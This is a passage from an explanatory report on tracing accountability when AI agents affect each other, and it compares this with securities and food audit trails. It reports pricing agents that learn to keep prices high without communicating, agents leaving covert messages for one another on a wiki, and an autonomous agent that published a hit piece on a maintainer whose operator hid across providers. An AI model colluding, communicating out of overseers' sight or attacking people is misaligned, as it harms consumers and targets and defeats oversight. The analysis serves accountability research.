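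Hu and colleagues then trace the misdirected search to a developer who failed to set limits on what the agent could retrieve. They infer this failure, which the monitor did not detect, from their view of what the developer should have done and from a list that assigns each component to a party.

Computing an answer for the order would therefore require the four companies to agree on who is responsible for each component, what each company should have foreseen, and how much weight each dimension gets. Hu and colleagues want parties to document their obligations and set the weights before deployment, but the buyer and the stock company have no contract in which to do so.

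## AI systems that affect each other through markets, web pages and shared files

In the order example, a chain of requests connects the buyer and the stock company, even though they have no contract. AI systems can also affect each other without such a chain, when one changes a price, a web page or a file and another later reads it and acts on it. Trace headers can't record this influence because they travel only with requests.

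### Two pricing agents with complete traces

Suppose the supplier and a rival sell the same item for $2 on their websites. Each has a pricing agent that checks the other's public price every two hours and then sets its own.

| Time | Trace | Price the agent read | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Supplier, 81d0 | Rival: $2.00 | Raised its price to $2.10 |
| 10:00 | Rival, c47e | Supplier: $2.10 | Raised its price to $2.10 |
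| 11:00 | Supplier, 39b2 | Rival: $2.10 | Raised its price to $2.20 |
| 12:00 | Rival, f516 | Supplier: $2.20 | Raised its price to $2.20 |

By noon, an order for 500 items costs $1,100 instead of $1,000. Each trace has a span for the price review, with child spans for fetching the other company's page, calling the language model and publishing the new price. No span is missing, and no trace contains an identifier from the other company.

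Fetching the page involves a web request, so the rival's web server could continue the supplier's trace, but this would only add a span for sending a stored page. The rival's agent had put $2.10 on that page an hour earlier, in a trace that had already ended. If both companies sold through an online marketplace, the marketplace would serve the page and the rival might have no record of the visit.

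If the supplier's agent had stayed at $2.00, the rival's agent would have had no price rise to match, and if the rival's agent had not matched the rise, the supplier's might have lowered its price again. Both companies therefore have a high causal contribution (κ), as the supplier and stock company did for the carton error, but here no step was a mistake and neither company's manager asked for a joint price rise.

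Much simpler software produced the same effect on Amazon in 2011. Eisen's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) described two sellers whose prices for a biology book had climbed into the millions. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), one seller's software set its price at 99.83% of the second seller's, while the second seller's software set its price at 127% of the first's. Each round of repricing therefore multiplied the price by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.27), which would take a $100 book to about $23 million in 52 rounds.

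Each price was a fixed multiple of the other, so anyone who recorded both for a few days could work out both rules. Agents that learn from experience, or that use a language model to weigh up months of prices, don't follow a fixed ratio like this.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The most detailed evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Since 2013, they have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time, and apps and websites publish the data. Drivers can use it to find cheap petrol, and pricing software to follow rivals' prices. Software that learns from such data became widely available in Germany in 2017.

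Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, analysed prices from every station in the country between January 2016 and December 2018. They couldn't observe which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for abrupt shifts in how many times a day a station changed its prices, the average size of those changes, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest shifts in at least two of these measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

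Adopting stations may also differ from others in ways that affect profits, such as having better managers. To deal with this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can encourage a station to adopt, but the head office's decision shouldn't depend on how well that particular station is run.

Adoption raised a station's margin (the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price) by 0.8 cents a litre on average, or about 9%. Stations with no competitor in their postcode had no significant increase. In postcodes with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted, but rose by 3.2 cents, or 38%, if both did.

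Stations without competitors did not gain, though they should have if the software had only predicted demand better. The timing also suggests that the programs were adapting to each other, because margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Each station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price. Assad and colleagues infer that the software learned that undercutting was unprofitable.

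The size of the effect varies between versions of the study. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how AI systems can cause harm together, repeats the 28% figure from an early draft. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarises the version accepted for publication. In that version, the average increase is about 15%, but almost 40% in markets where two or three stations compete and all of them adopted algorithmic pricing. Ershov gave a figure of 30% for the same kind of market in a 2024 talk for MSI. The published paper (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) still finds that margins in these small markets rise only if every station adopts algorithmic pricing.

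The study can't show which software each station used. Two stations with the same vendor might have been following one system's advice rather than using two systems that reacted to each other. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software to find out. The market has also changed since 2018. Germany now lets stations raise prices only once a day, at noon. DICE, a competition research institute in Düsseldorf, found that margins rose after the reform, particularly in the south.

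### Language-model agents in simulated markets

A simulation lets researchers see everything each agent reads and writes. In the main experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two firms each used GPT-4 to set prices for 300 periods. In every period, each agent saw its own sales and profits, both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, and the plans it had written for itself in the previous period. The agents couldn't send each other messages and weren't told that the competitor was also software.

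The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two instructions. Both set the goal of the highest long-run profit. The first repeated that goal, while the second included a statement that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, which is the price each firm would choose if they competed only once. Prices were higher under the first instruction, and profits came close to those of a monopolist. An auditor who read that instruction would find nothing about cooperating with a rival or avoiding competition.

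Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' written plans, about one in 370, mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early period, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose its price again. They did this with three sentences, for both agents, at 12 points in each of the 42 runs, for a total of 3,024 combinations. The agents set substantially higher prices than they had originally.

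This is strong evidence of cause because the researchers could rerun the same moment with one thing changed. In a real market, nobody can reset conditions or replay a rival's agent. The test also established how one agent's own notes affected its prices. To assess the effect of the rival's prices, the researchers relied on a statistical pattern in which agents responded to a rival's price cut by charging lower prices for several periods.

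The main experiment used a model from 2023, but Fish and colleagues found the same result with GPT-5.2. It is less clear how far the result extends to more varied markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level when they were alike. The increase fell to 10% when one agent was more patient than the other, and to 7% when one had better data. Collusion also broke down when more competitors were added or when a language model was paired with an older kind of learning algorithm. Fish and colleagues, by contrast, report that their results hold when firms use different pricing algorithms.

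*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why results differ. It uses a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. When seven conventional learning algorithms were paired in this market, prices ended near the competitive level in 25 of the 28 possible pairings after 10 million periods. Language-model agents could keep prices high in the same market, depending on how the researchers set them up.

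Agents that saw the raw price history and chose one price every period kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw a summary and chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, only once every 25 periods moved their prices towards the competitive level. When agents with different setups competed, one sometimes held a high price while the other sold just below it, which kept both prices well above cost.

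Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine more than an agent's prompt and model. An investigator therefore also needs records of what history the agent saw, in what form, how often it acted and what notes it carried forward. An OpenTelemetry span that names the model and the agent's version would contain none of these unless the company had added them.

### Text that another agent wrote

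Prices carry much less information than a web page, a code repository or a memory file that several agents share. Such text can influence an agent that reads it, even if the writer didn't intend this. Suppose another company's agent posted, correctly at the time, that the stock tool counts single items. If the supplier's agent read that post after the change to cartons, it might see no reason to check the unit. Its trace would show that it fetched the page, but the agent that wrote the post would have finished its task weeks earlier.

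Agents also use public pages to reach each other. *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* (Lacsina, September 2026) reported that researchers had found thousands of agents leaving messages for one another on an obscure German wiki. Outside researchers linked the agents to OpenAI, and within days Reuters published *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026).

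### An agent whose operator was unknown

Even when an agent's writing is public, readers may not know who was running the agent. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. The agent behind the account went by MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. Shambaugh's first post about the agent, stored on the Longterm Wiki, described its owner as unknown.

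The account name connected the agent's actions to each other but not to a person. Public timestamps showed activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack published 8 hours in. In a follow-up archived in the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh called this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but accepted that the operator might have directed the attack. The timestamps make it unlikely that one person typed every action, but the public record would look the same if an operator had ordered the attack in a one-minute message.

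The operator later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's account, also stored on the Longterm Wiki, the operator called the agent a social experiment and said it ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

An investigator would therefore have had to find several model providers, match accounts that shared no identifier, and get permission to read each provider's records. The operator's machine may have held the only complete log. Without it, the public had to rely on an anonymous person's account of the agent's instructions.

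### Recording reads and writes

If every version of a price or page has its own identifier, companies can record which version each agent wrote and which it read. In PROV's terms, the first three price changes in the example would look like this:

```
wasGeneratedBy(sup:price-v2, sup:review-81d0)
used(riv:review-c47e, sup:price-v2)
wasGeneratedBy(riv:price-v2, riv:review-c47e)
used(sup:review-39b2, riv:price-v2)
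wasGeneratedBy(sup:price-v3, sup:review-39b2)
```

An investigator can now trace the supplier's $2.20 price back to the rival's $2.10, and then to the supplier's own first increase. The price version serves as a shared identifier, as a trace-id does for a request.

Wikis and code repositories keep a history of writes, but they rarely keep a usable history of reads. A website could log each visitor, but its operator would then learn which competitors were watching its prices. Alternatively, the agent reading the page could store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact text it received. If the publisher keeps old versions of the page, an investigator can hash them to find the one the agent read, even if the two companies never agreed on an identifier. This fails if the agent read a summary, or if the page included text that changes on every visit, such as the time.

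Content could also carry an identifier for its author. A signature on the post about Shambaugh might have named the operator, or a service that knew the operator's name. But an operator who wants to stay anonymous can publish on a site that doesn't require signatures, and another agent can copy the text without the signature. Author identifiers are therefore most useful on platforms that can refuse unsigned content.

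The number of possible effects grows quickly. A page with 1,000 readers has 1,000 possible effects, and if each reader then writes a page that 1,000 others read, there are a million paths after two steps. Similarly, if pricing agents for 100 sellers each check the other 99 sellers every hour, they generate 9,900 reads an hour, or 237,600 a day, for one product. Companies could store that many short entries cheaply, but investigating each one would be impractical.

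Most of the recorded reads would also be irrelevant. If the rival's wholesale cost rose by 10 cents that morning, the rival's agent might have charged $2.10 whatever the supplier did, but the record would still show that it read the supplier's price first. Replaying the decision 20 times with the supplier's price and 20 times without it could help show whether that price affected the decision. For a page with 1,000 readers, the same test would take 40,000 runs and access to every reader's agent.

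Influence is also possible when there is no record that an agent read a page, because the same information can reach the agent through another page or through its model's training data. Fish and colleagues made sure that nobody used their agents' queries for training, which ruled out the second route in their experiment. A company that uses a commercial model may not be able to check for it.

### Evidence from whole populations

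Monitoring many agents together can reveal a pattern even when nobody can trace the individual effects. Reid and colleagues place population-scale failures in their least governed tier, open environments. Automated traders reacting to one another's orders caused a similar difficulty in the 2010 Flash Crash. The operator of a marketplace or website is often the only party that can observe all the agents at once. The German stations are unusual because a public authority collects every price.

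Read records are more useful at this scale than in a single dispute, because they show which agents to compare. Suppose 1,000 purchasing agents read a page with the wrong unit of count, and 40 of them order the wrong quantity. Among 1,000 similar agents that didn't read it, 10 make the same mistake. The page then probably caused about 30 of the 40 errors, but nobody can say which 30. Any one of the 40 buyers can say only that the page was about 75% likely to be the cause. (If the page also prevented some errors, it caused more than 30.)

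Similarly, in the petrol study's two-station markets, the margin on 50 litres was an average of €1.60 higher (50 × 3.2 cents) where both stations adopted the software. This average can't show that a particular station overcharged a particular driver on a given day.

Such comparisons work only if the groups are otherwise alike. They can mislead because AI systems often share a model or vendor, and may therefore act alike without affecting each other. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) found a common source of this kind in an electricity market where battery operators pay outside providers to construct their bids. Bids from the same provider moved together more than bids from different providers, and the gap widened after a reform in July 2025 gave everyone better information about the state of the market. The study attributes this to each provider turning the same information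 into similar bids for all its customers.

Random changes can help show whether sellers' agents are reacting to each other or to a common source. If a marketplace delayed one seller's price updates at random and its rivals' price changes were then delayed too, the rivals would probably be reacting to that seller. If the rivals' prices changed at the usual time, a common source would be more likely. The marketplace could run this test without inspecting any agent, though sellers might object.

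Averages are also of little use under competition law, which focuses on communication between companies. Clark and Ershov point out that in most jurisdictions a company wouldn't break the law by adopting pricing software on its own, even if prices rise as a result. They suggest that authorities could test algorithms in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag any that punish a rival's price cuts to keep prices high. Given what Bichler and colleagues found, such a test would need to run each agent as its owner deploys it, with the same price history, memory and schedule, and against several kinds of rival.

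## The Consolidated Audit Trail in US securities markets

US authorities collect records of nearly every order to buy or sell shares. Brokers and exchanges report how they handled each order to one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which joins the reports into a history of the order. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, proposed the CAT 20 days after a crash that took regulators months to reconstruct.

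### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling that day on news of the European debt crisis. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. they fell more than 5% further within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Some securities briefly traded for one cent.

The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) calls reconstructing a few hours of trading "an enormous undertaking". The work involved millions of trades and hundreds of millions of data points, and the market had no standard way to create, format or collect the records. In the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract that tracks an index of 500 large US companies, about 250 firms handled trades for thousands of accounts between 2 and 3 p.m. Thomases adds in *A Step in the Right Direction* that dozens of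 regulators had to work through separate audit trails whose data didn't match and was sometimes wrong.

The preliminary report on the crash of 6 May 2010 came out after 12 days. The final report followed on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, according to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. It placed one large order near the start of the chain of events: an asset manager's sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, made through a program that aimed for 9% of recent trading volume regardless of price. NBC5, citing a document that Reuters had obtained, named the seller as Waddell & Reed.

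CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected. In a response quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME called the sales a legitimate hedge and pointed out that they made up 1.3% of the day's volume, and less than 9% while the orders were running. It also argued that market sentiment was evident before the sales began. The two sides disagreed about how much the order mattered, not about its size, so better records alone wouldn't have settled the dispute.

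In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, with manipulating the E-mini, including on the day of the crash. Sarao had placed large orders and cancelled them before anyone could trade against them, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Spoofing is hard to find in a list of completed trades because the list omits cancelled orders.

### Rule 613

Before CAT, the SEC could ask brokers for data on completed trades through the electronic blue sheets system. Separate audit trails covered orders for shares and for options. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that combining these sources was slow and prone to error. Some had no fields in common, so regulators couldn't match their records accurately.

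The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) set out the remedy, Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA, the body that oversees brokers, to build a single system. They submitted a plan in 2014, and the SEC approved it in 2016. The exchanges and FINRA declared the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the SEC proposed it.

CAT includes cancelled orders, which makes it useful against spoofing. But it covers shares and share options, not futures, so if the Flash Crash happened again in the same way, the database that the SEC created in response would include neither the 75,000-contract sale nor Sarao's orders.

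### One order, two brokers and an exchange

Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 500 shares. Broker A passes the order to Broker B, which sends it to an exchange. With invented numbers and most fields left out, the reports would look like this:

| Event | Reported by | Reporter's own number | Number shared with the other firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receives the customer's order | Broker A | A-51 | |
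| 2. Routes it to Broker B | Broker A | A-51 | R-7 |
| 3. Receives it from Broker A | Broker B | B-902 | R-7 |
| 4. Routes it to the exchange | Broker B | B-902 | R-33 |
| 5. Receives it from Broker B | Exchange | X-440 | R-33 |
| 6. Executes the trade | Exchange | X-440 | |

FINRA CAT, the company that runs the database, joins these in what the plan calls a "daisy chain". R-7 appears in reports from both brokers, so it connects A-51 to B-902, and R-33 connects B-902 to X-440. The database then assigns one CAT-Order-ID to all six events. An investigator who starts from the trade can follow it back to the customer's order and see every change or cancellation on the way.

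In trace-header terms, every firm restarts the trace and must record the pair of identifiers. No single identifier is used along the whole route, which avoids the correlation risk of a shared trace-id. However, everyone depends on the collector, which is the only party that can see the whole chain.

Because both firms report each handover, comparing their reports exposes many gaps that an ordinary trace would hide. If Broker B mistypes R-7 or forgets event 3, Broker A's route has no matching receipt. Some trading firms want the SEC to stop requiring what they regard as duplicate reports of orders sent to exchanges. Dropping those reports would save money but remove this check.

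The CAT-Order-ID is also meant to connect orders that a broker splits or combines, but this has been difficult in practice. The SEC has temporarily excused firms from some reporting on "representative" orders, which brokers place to fill their customers' orders.

### Clocks and corrections

Investigators can use shared numbers to put the events of one order in sequence. To compare orders from unrelated customers, they need the times, so firms' clocks have to agree. An SEC proposal from November 2026 would require most clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Clocks used only for manual orders and for allocating shares to accounts could be off by up to a second. Firms would check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years.

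Two clocks that both meet the 50-millisecond limit can still differ by 100 milliseconds if one is fast and the other slow. Broker B might therefore appear to receive the order before Broker A sent it, though R-7 would show the true sequence. But if two unrelated orders reached different exchanges 20 milliseconds apart, the recorded times couldn't reliably show which came first. Trading programs react much faster than that, so the record doesn't reliably show which of two programs moved the price and which followed.

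Firms also make mistakes, and CAT gives them a fixed time to correct them:

| Deadline (Eastern time) | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1 after the trade, 8 a.m. | Firms report their events |
| Day 1, noon | FINRA CAT tells firms about errors from its first checks |
| Day 2, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the raw data |
| Day 3, 8 a.m. | Firms resubmit corrected reports |
| Day 6, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see corrected and linked data |

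The exchanges have suggested a cheaper schedule with only two rounds of error messages. A firm could still send later corrections, but it wouldn't find out whether they had worked. Brokers objected that they would have too little time and that the data would become less accurate.

The SEC asked in April 2026 whether CAT should have to meet a specified error rate, and how to calculate one. Even a very low rate would leave many broken chains. Firms reported 154 trillion events in 2024, so if one in a thousand had failed to link, that would have been 154 billion events.

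### Cost

The 2016 plan forecast about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the SEC estimated that running the system would cost $55.8 million. Volume in 2024 was more than ten times the forecast, and the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, complained that costs had "ballooned beyond belief".

CAT costs less per record than planned, though. The 2016 figures imply about $3.80 per million records, while the first 2025 budget divided by 2024's volume gives about $1.60. The overrun is mainly due to the volume of trading and quoting, although critics also blame an unnecessarily complex design. These figures exclude what brokers spend preparing their own reports.

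The exchanges and the SEC have since cut the budget to about $156 million for 2026, partly by relaxing deadlines for linking and by reprocessing fewer late records. The largest of the changes, which the SEC approved in March, is the deletion of data older than three years, according to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026). The authorities charged Sarao almost five years after the Flash Crash, so a database with this limit could have deleted the evidence by then.

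The audit trail omits some events because capturing them would cost too much. Traders on exchange floors still call out some orders and quotes, and the exchanges wanted these permanently exempted from reporting. One cost estimate assumed that every floor participant would need to hire a full-time employee to report them. The SEC thought cheaper methods were possible and granted the exemption only until July 2030.

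### Security and surveillance

CAT's original design would have put customers' names, addresses and social security numbers in the same system as their trades. The American Securities Association, a trade group for financial firms, has led the opposition. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) quotes the association's president describing CAT as "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The association also argues that collecting personal data from people not suspected of wrongdoing violates the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the system.

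The SEC replies that CAT has strict controls. Regulators may use it only for regulatory purposes, and the system encrypts data, logs use and limits each user's access by job. But controls can fail at the regulator too. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) describes how the association seized on an official investigation into leaked SEC case files.

The critics have largely won this argument. In 2020 the SEC stopped requiring social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025 it also stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. An order in January 2026 made these changes permanent, extended them to foreign customers and companies, and let the exchanges delete the personal data they already held.

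Regulators can still follow one customer across several brokers. Each broker converts the customer's social security or tax number into a code, and an isolated part of CAT converts that code into a customer identifier. The same person should get the same identifier at every broker. This method works less well for foreign customers, who may give different identity documents to different brokers and end up with several identifiers.

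A regulator who wants a customer's name now has to ask the broker, usually through the blue-sheet system, and the broker has ten business days to answer. This makes routine surveillance of named people harder. It also moves some of the risk to blue-sheet responses. One commenter warned the SEC that a single response could contain hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. Removing names doesn't make a trading history anonymous, either. Someone who gained access to CAT and knew the time and size of a few of a person's trades might find that person's identifier and see the rest of their trades.

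Even so, the compromise works well for a joined record. The database needs to link orders from the same customer, and it can do that without identifying the customer.

### Who pays, and who is in charge

Exchanges and brokers have shared the cost of CAT under funding rules that the SEC approves. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the 2023 rules after the American Securities Association sued. The exchanges kept CAT running on reserves. The SEC approved revised rules in March 2026, and the association challenged them within days.

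Brokers argue that the SEC should pay for CAT because it is the SEC's regulatory tool. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, argues that the money should come from the SEC budget that Congress approves. The SEC, which decides what CAT must do, would then also have to justify the cost. Investors might not notice much difference, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, which generally pass them on to brokers, who pass them on to customers.

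On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613, take over the audit trail from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it, and ask Congress to fund it. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same data as now, but directly to the SEC or a company it appoints. The proposal is roughly what SIFMA wanted, and SIFMA endorsed it in a statement published by Traders Magazine, *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The SEC is taking comments until 25 January 2027, and Rule 613 remains in force in the meantime.

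### What the four companies would need

CAT joins records across thousands of competing firms, which no technical standard for agents has done. It had some advantages that those standards lack.

Only registered brokers and exchanges can handle these orders, so the SEC knows who should report and can punish those that don't. By contrast, anyone can run an agent or offer a tool. In the order example, the payment company is most like a broker, because payment firms usually need a licence. The stock company needs no licence to rent out software, and no authority has a list of such companies.

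The events are also few and familiar. A firm receives an order, routes it, changes it, cancels it or executes it, and 500 shares means the same thing to everyone. (The firms still send their reports in several formats, and SEC staff say this causes trouble later.) A charge or refund would fit a short list like this, but a call to `reserve_stock` wouldn't, because each tool's developer decides what its operations and quantities mean. If the supplier and the stock company had reported to a system like CAT without a field for the unit, both would have reported 500, and the system would have matched the reports without detecting that the units differed.

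The law requires brokers to report, whereas MCP and A2A leave tracing optional. Brokers also all report to the same place, while the four companies in the order have no common collector and no reason to trust one that any of them ran.

An online marketplace could supply most of this by contract. It could register every agent that trades there, define a short list of events with units, and refuse service to companies that don't report. That might cover the buyer and the supplier, but it would cover the stock company only if the rules extended to sellers' own suppliers. Public tools on the open web would be even harder to cover.

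A central store also needs rules about who can use its data. CAT's rules bar private litigants from using its data. If the same rule applied to the order, CAT's data could help the buyer recover the $11,000 overcharge only if a regulator took up the case.

### Orders without reasons

CAT's history of an order begins when a broker receives it. Customers don't report to CAT, so the history doesn't include what led the customer to place the order.

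If an asset manager sold shares today with a program like the one from 2010, CAT would show a long series of sell orders, and an investigator could work out that they made up about 9% of the volume. CAT would not show the instruction to ignore the price, or whether the manager had knowingly accepted the danger or had left a setting blank. Spoofing raises the same problem, since an honest trader who changes their mind also places an order and cancels it. A repeated pattern is good evidence of intent, but prosecutors usually want messages or program code as well.

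If an AI agent made the trade, more of the explanation would be missing. The agent might have sold because of its owner's instructions, a false news story or another program's prices, and each would produce the same entry in CAT. A regulator could use the entry to find the broker, and then the customer through the broker. The customer might still have the agent's prompts and the text it had read, but Rule 613 does not require the customer to keep them.

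## Lot and package tracing in food and medicines

Food and medicine companies mostly keep their own records, which investigators collect when something goes wrong, whereas share-trading firms report to one database before any investigation begins. Codes that travel with the goods link each company's records to the next company's. Investigators can follow these links back to the source of a bad product, and companies can use them to find and recall everything made from a bad batch.

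### One step back, one step forward

Since 2002, US law has required most food companies to record who supplied each food and who received it next. *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the requirement left out farms and restaurants, the two ends of the chain. In its example, food passes from a grower to a packer, a repacker, a distributor and finally a restaurant. Only the repacker knows which packer it used, so an investigator can't contact the packer until the repacker identifies it.

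Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), each company had up to 24 hours to produce its records, so the three companies in the middle could take three days in total without breaking the rule. If each of the three also had three possible suppliers that week and didn't record which delivery went where, tracing back from one restaurant would lead to 27 possible growers.

Investigators narrow the search by looking for a supplier that several restaurants and shops have in common. The Institute of Food Technologists, a scientific society, tested this for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2011 and 2012 by running mock investigations of tomatoes and of processed foods containing chicken, peanuts and red pepper. Companies' systems could support some tracing, but they lacked a common vocabulary and standard records. The FDA concluded that one-step records weren't always enough to find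 the common supplier.

In the best-known example, staff at the retailer Walmart needed almost seven days to trace a packet of sliced mangoes to its farm. In a later pilot with IBM, software did it in 2.2 seconds. But the software searched records that suppliers had already entered into a shared system, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of collecting data in advance.

### The US food traceability rule

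Section 204 of the 2011 Food Safety Modernization Act (FSMA) required FDA to mandate better records for high-risk foods. FDA published the rule in 2022. It covers foods such as leafy greens, tomatoes, melons, soft cheeses, eggs, nut butters and some seafood. About 323,000 US businesses handle the covered foods.

The rule names seven "critical tracking events": harvesting, cooling, initial packing, the first receipt of seafood on land, shipping, receiving and transformation. For each event, a company records "key data elements". When it receives lettuce, for example, these include the lot code, a description of the product, the place it came from, and the quantity with its unit of measure. A quantity of "500" with no unit would be incomplete, so the rule addresses the kind of mistake that caused the carton error.

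A traceability lot code identifies one batch of food. The Code of Federal Regulations section *When must I assign traceability lot codes to foods* requires a company to assign a code when it first packs a food, first receives seafood on land, or transforms a food. The company must not create a new code when it only ships the food. In trace-header terms, a company may restart the trace only when it transforms the food, and it must then record the link to the earlier trace.

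Each later record must also identify the company that assigned the code, so an investigator at the restaurant can go straight to the packer without asking the distributor. Companies must now send a sortable spreadsheet but still have 24 hours to answer, so most of the time saved comes from asking fewer companies in sequence. The rule also lets a distributor give a reference, such as a web address, in place of the packer's location. FDA can then find the packer without the distributor revealing its supplier to customers. The supplier in the order example might accept a similar compromise.

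No company has to comply yet. The original compliance date was 20 January 2026. In August 2025, FDA's *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* proposed moving it to 20 July 2028, and in November Congress barred FDA from spending money on enforcement before then. FDA's system for analysing the records is unfinished.

Section 780 of the same law directs FDA to look for "additional flexibilities" in how companies track lots. In *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*, Marler (2026), a lawyer who represents outbreak victims, warns that this could severely weaken the rule if Congress carries the provision into its next funding bill. Current funding expires on 11 December. Marler calls the lot code "the only element of the rule that shortens a traceback". This slightly overstates it, since standard spreadsheets should help too, but without the code investigators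 would have to go back to matching deliveries by date.

### Bagged salad from two farms

Suppose a processor buys lettuce from two farms, washes and shreds it together, and packs it into bags.

| Event | Company | Lot code | Amount | Made from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | Farm A | A-12 | 600 kg | |
| Packing | Farm B | B-7 | 400 kg | |
| Transformation | Processor | M-31 | 4,000 bags of 250 g | 600 kg of A-12 and 400 kg of B-7 |
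| Shipping | Distributor | M-31 | 40 bags | |

The processor has to give the salad a new code because neither old code describes the mixture. According to Azzule's *Transformation Requirements for FSMA 204* (2024), the record must contain the code and quantity of each incoming lot, and the new lot's code, quantity, date and place of production.

If Farm A discovers that A-12 is contaminated, the processor can search for every lot made from it. The processor then has to recall all 4,000 bags of M-31, because nobody can separate the 60% of the lettuce that came from Farm A.

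Tracing backwards is less certain. If people fall ill after eating M-31, the source could be either farm or the processor's equipment. Suppose the processor also made M-32 from A-12 and lettuce from Farm C, and people who ate that salad fell ill too. Both lots contain A-12 and went through the same machines, so either could be the source. If a third lot, made that day on the same machines with lettuce from Farms B and C, caused no illness, Farm A is the likely source.

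The quantities provide a check that trace headers don't have. If the processor left B-7 out of its record, the record would show 600 kg of lettuce going in and 1,000 kg of salad coming out. An investigator would know that an input was missing, even with no record from Farm B.

How much the processor has to recall also depends on how it runs the machines. If it keeps topping up the same tank all day, each lot may contain lettuce from every earlier one. Emptying and cleaning the tank between lots limits how far contamination from one delivery can spread.

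### Mixed pallets and opened cases

Warehouses have had the most trouble with lot codes. A pallet may arrive with several lots, and workers may put cases from different lots in the same storage slot. Some companies told the FDA that they would have to scan every case to know which lots they sent to which shop.

Many warehouses instead infer lot codes from when each lot arrived and the order in which workers are supposed to pick the cases. FDA's *Identifying Additional Flexibilities for Satisfying the Food Traceability Rule's Lot-Level Tracking Requirement* reports that companies described this as fairly accurate, but gives no error rate. It discusses letting a warehouse record a range of possible lots, or its best inference with alternatives. For example, a shipment might be listed as ten boxes each of lots 5, 6 and 7, possibly with some of lots 4 and 8.

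Listing several possible lot codes is more honest than listing a single code that may be wrong, but it makes recalls wider. If every shipment contained one lot and its record listed three, a recall of one lot would cover about three times as many shipments as necessary. FDA has asked whether to cap the number of codes and how to keep the option from reducing the rule's benefits.

A lot code can also get lost when a warehouse opens a case to send three tubs of salad to a small shop, because the code may be on the case but not on the tubs. FDA doesn't require the code to be on the packaging, according to the Produce Traceability Initiative's *PTI FSMA 204 Implementation Guidance* (2024). An invoice that includes the code is enough, as long as someone can match the invoice to the food.

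### The 2026 lettuce outbreak

In summer 2026, an outbreak of Cyclospora, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, showed how much a few days can matter. The parasite had contaminated iceberg lettuce from Taylor Farms de Mexico. *Cyclospora Outbreak, July 2026* (2026), from the US public health agency CDC, dates the first linked illness to 14 June. FDA announced on 16 July that its trace had converged on a single supplier, and the company began a recall the next day, 33 days after that first illness. On the peak day, before the recall, more than 1,000 people were infected. Laboratories eventually confirmed 12,883 cases.

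Marler, whose firm represents many of the victims, says the trace took weeks and blames much of the delay on records that probably lacked matching lot codes. FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026) doesn't give the trace's start date or the cause of any delay, so it neither confirms nor contradicts his account.

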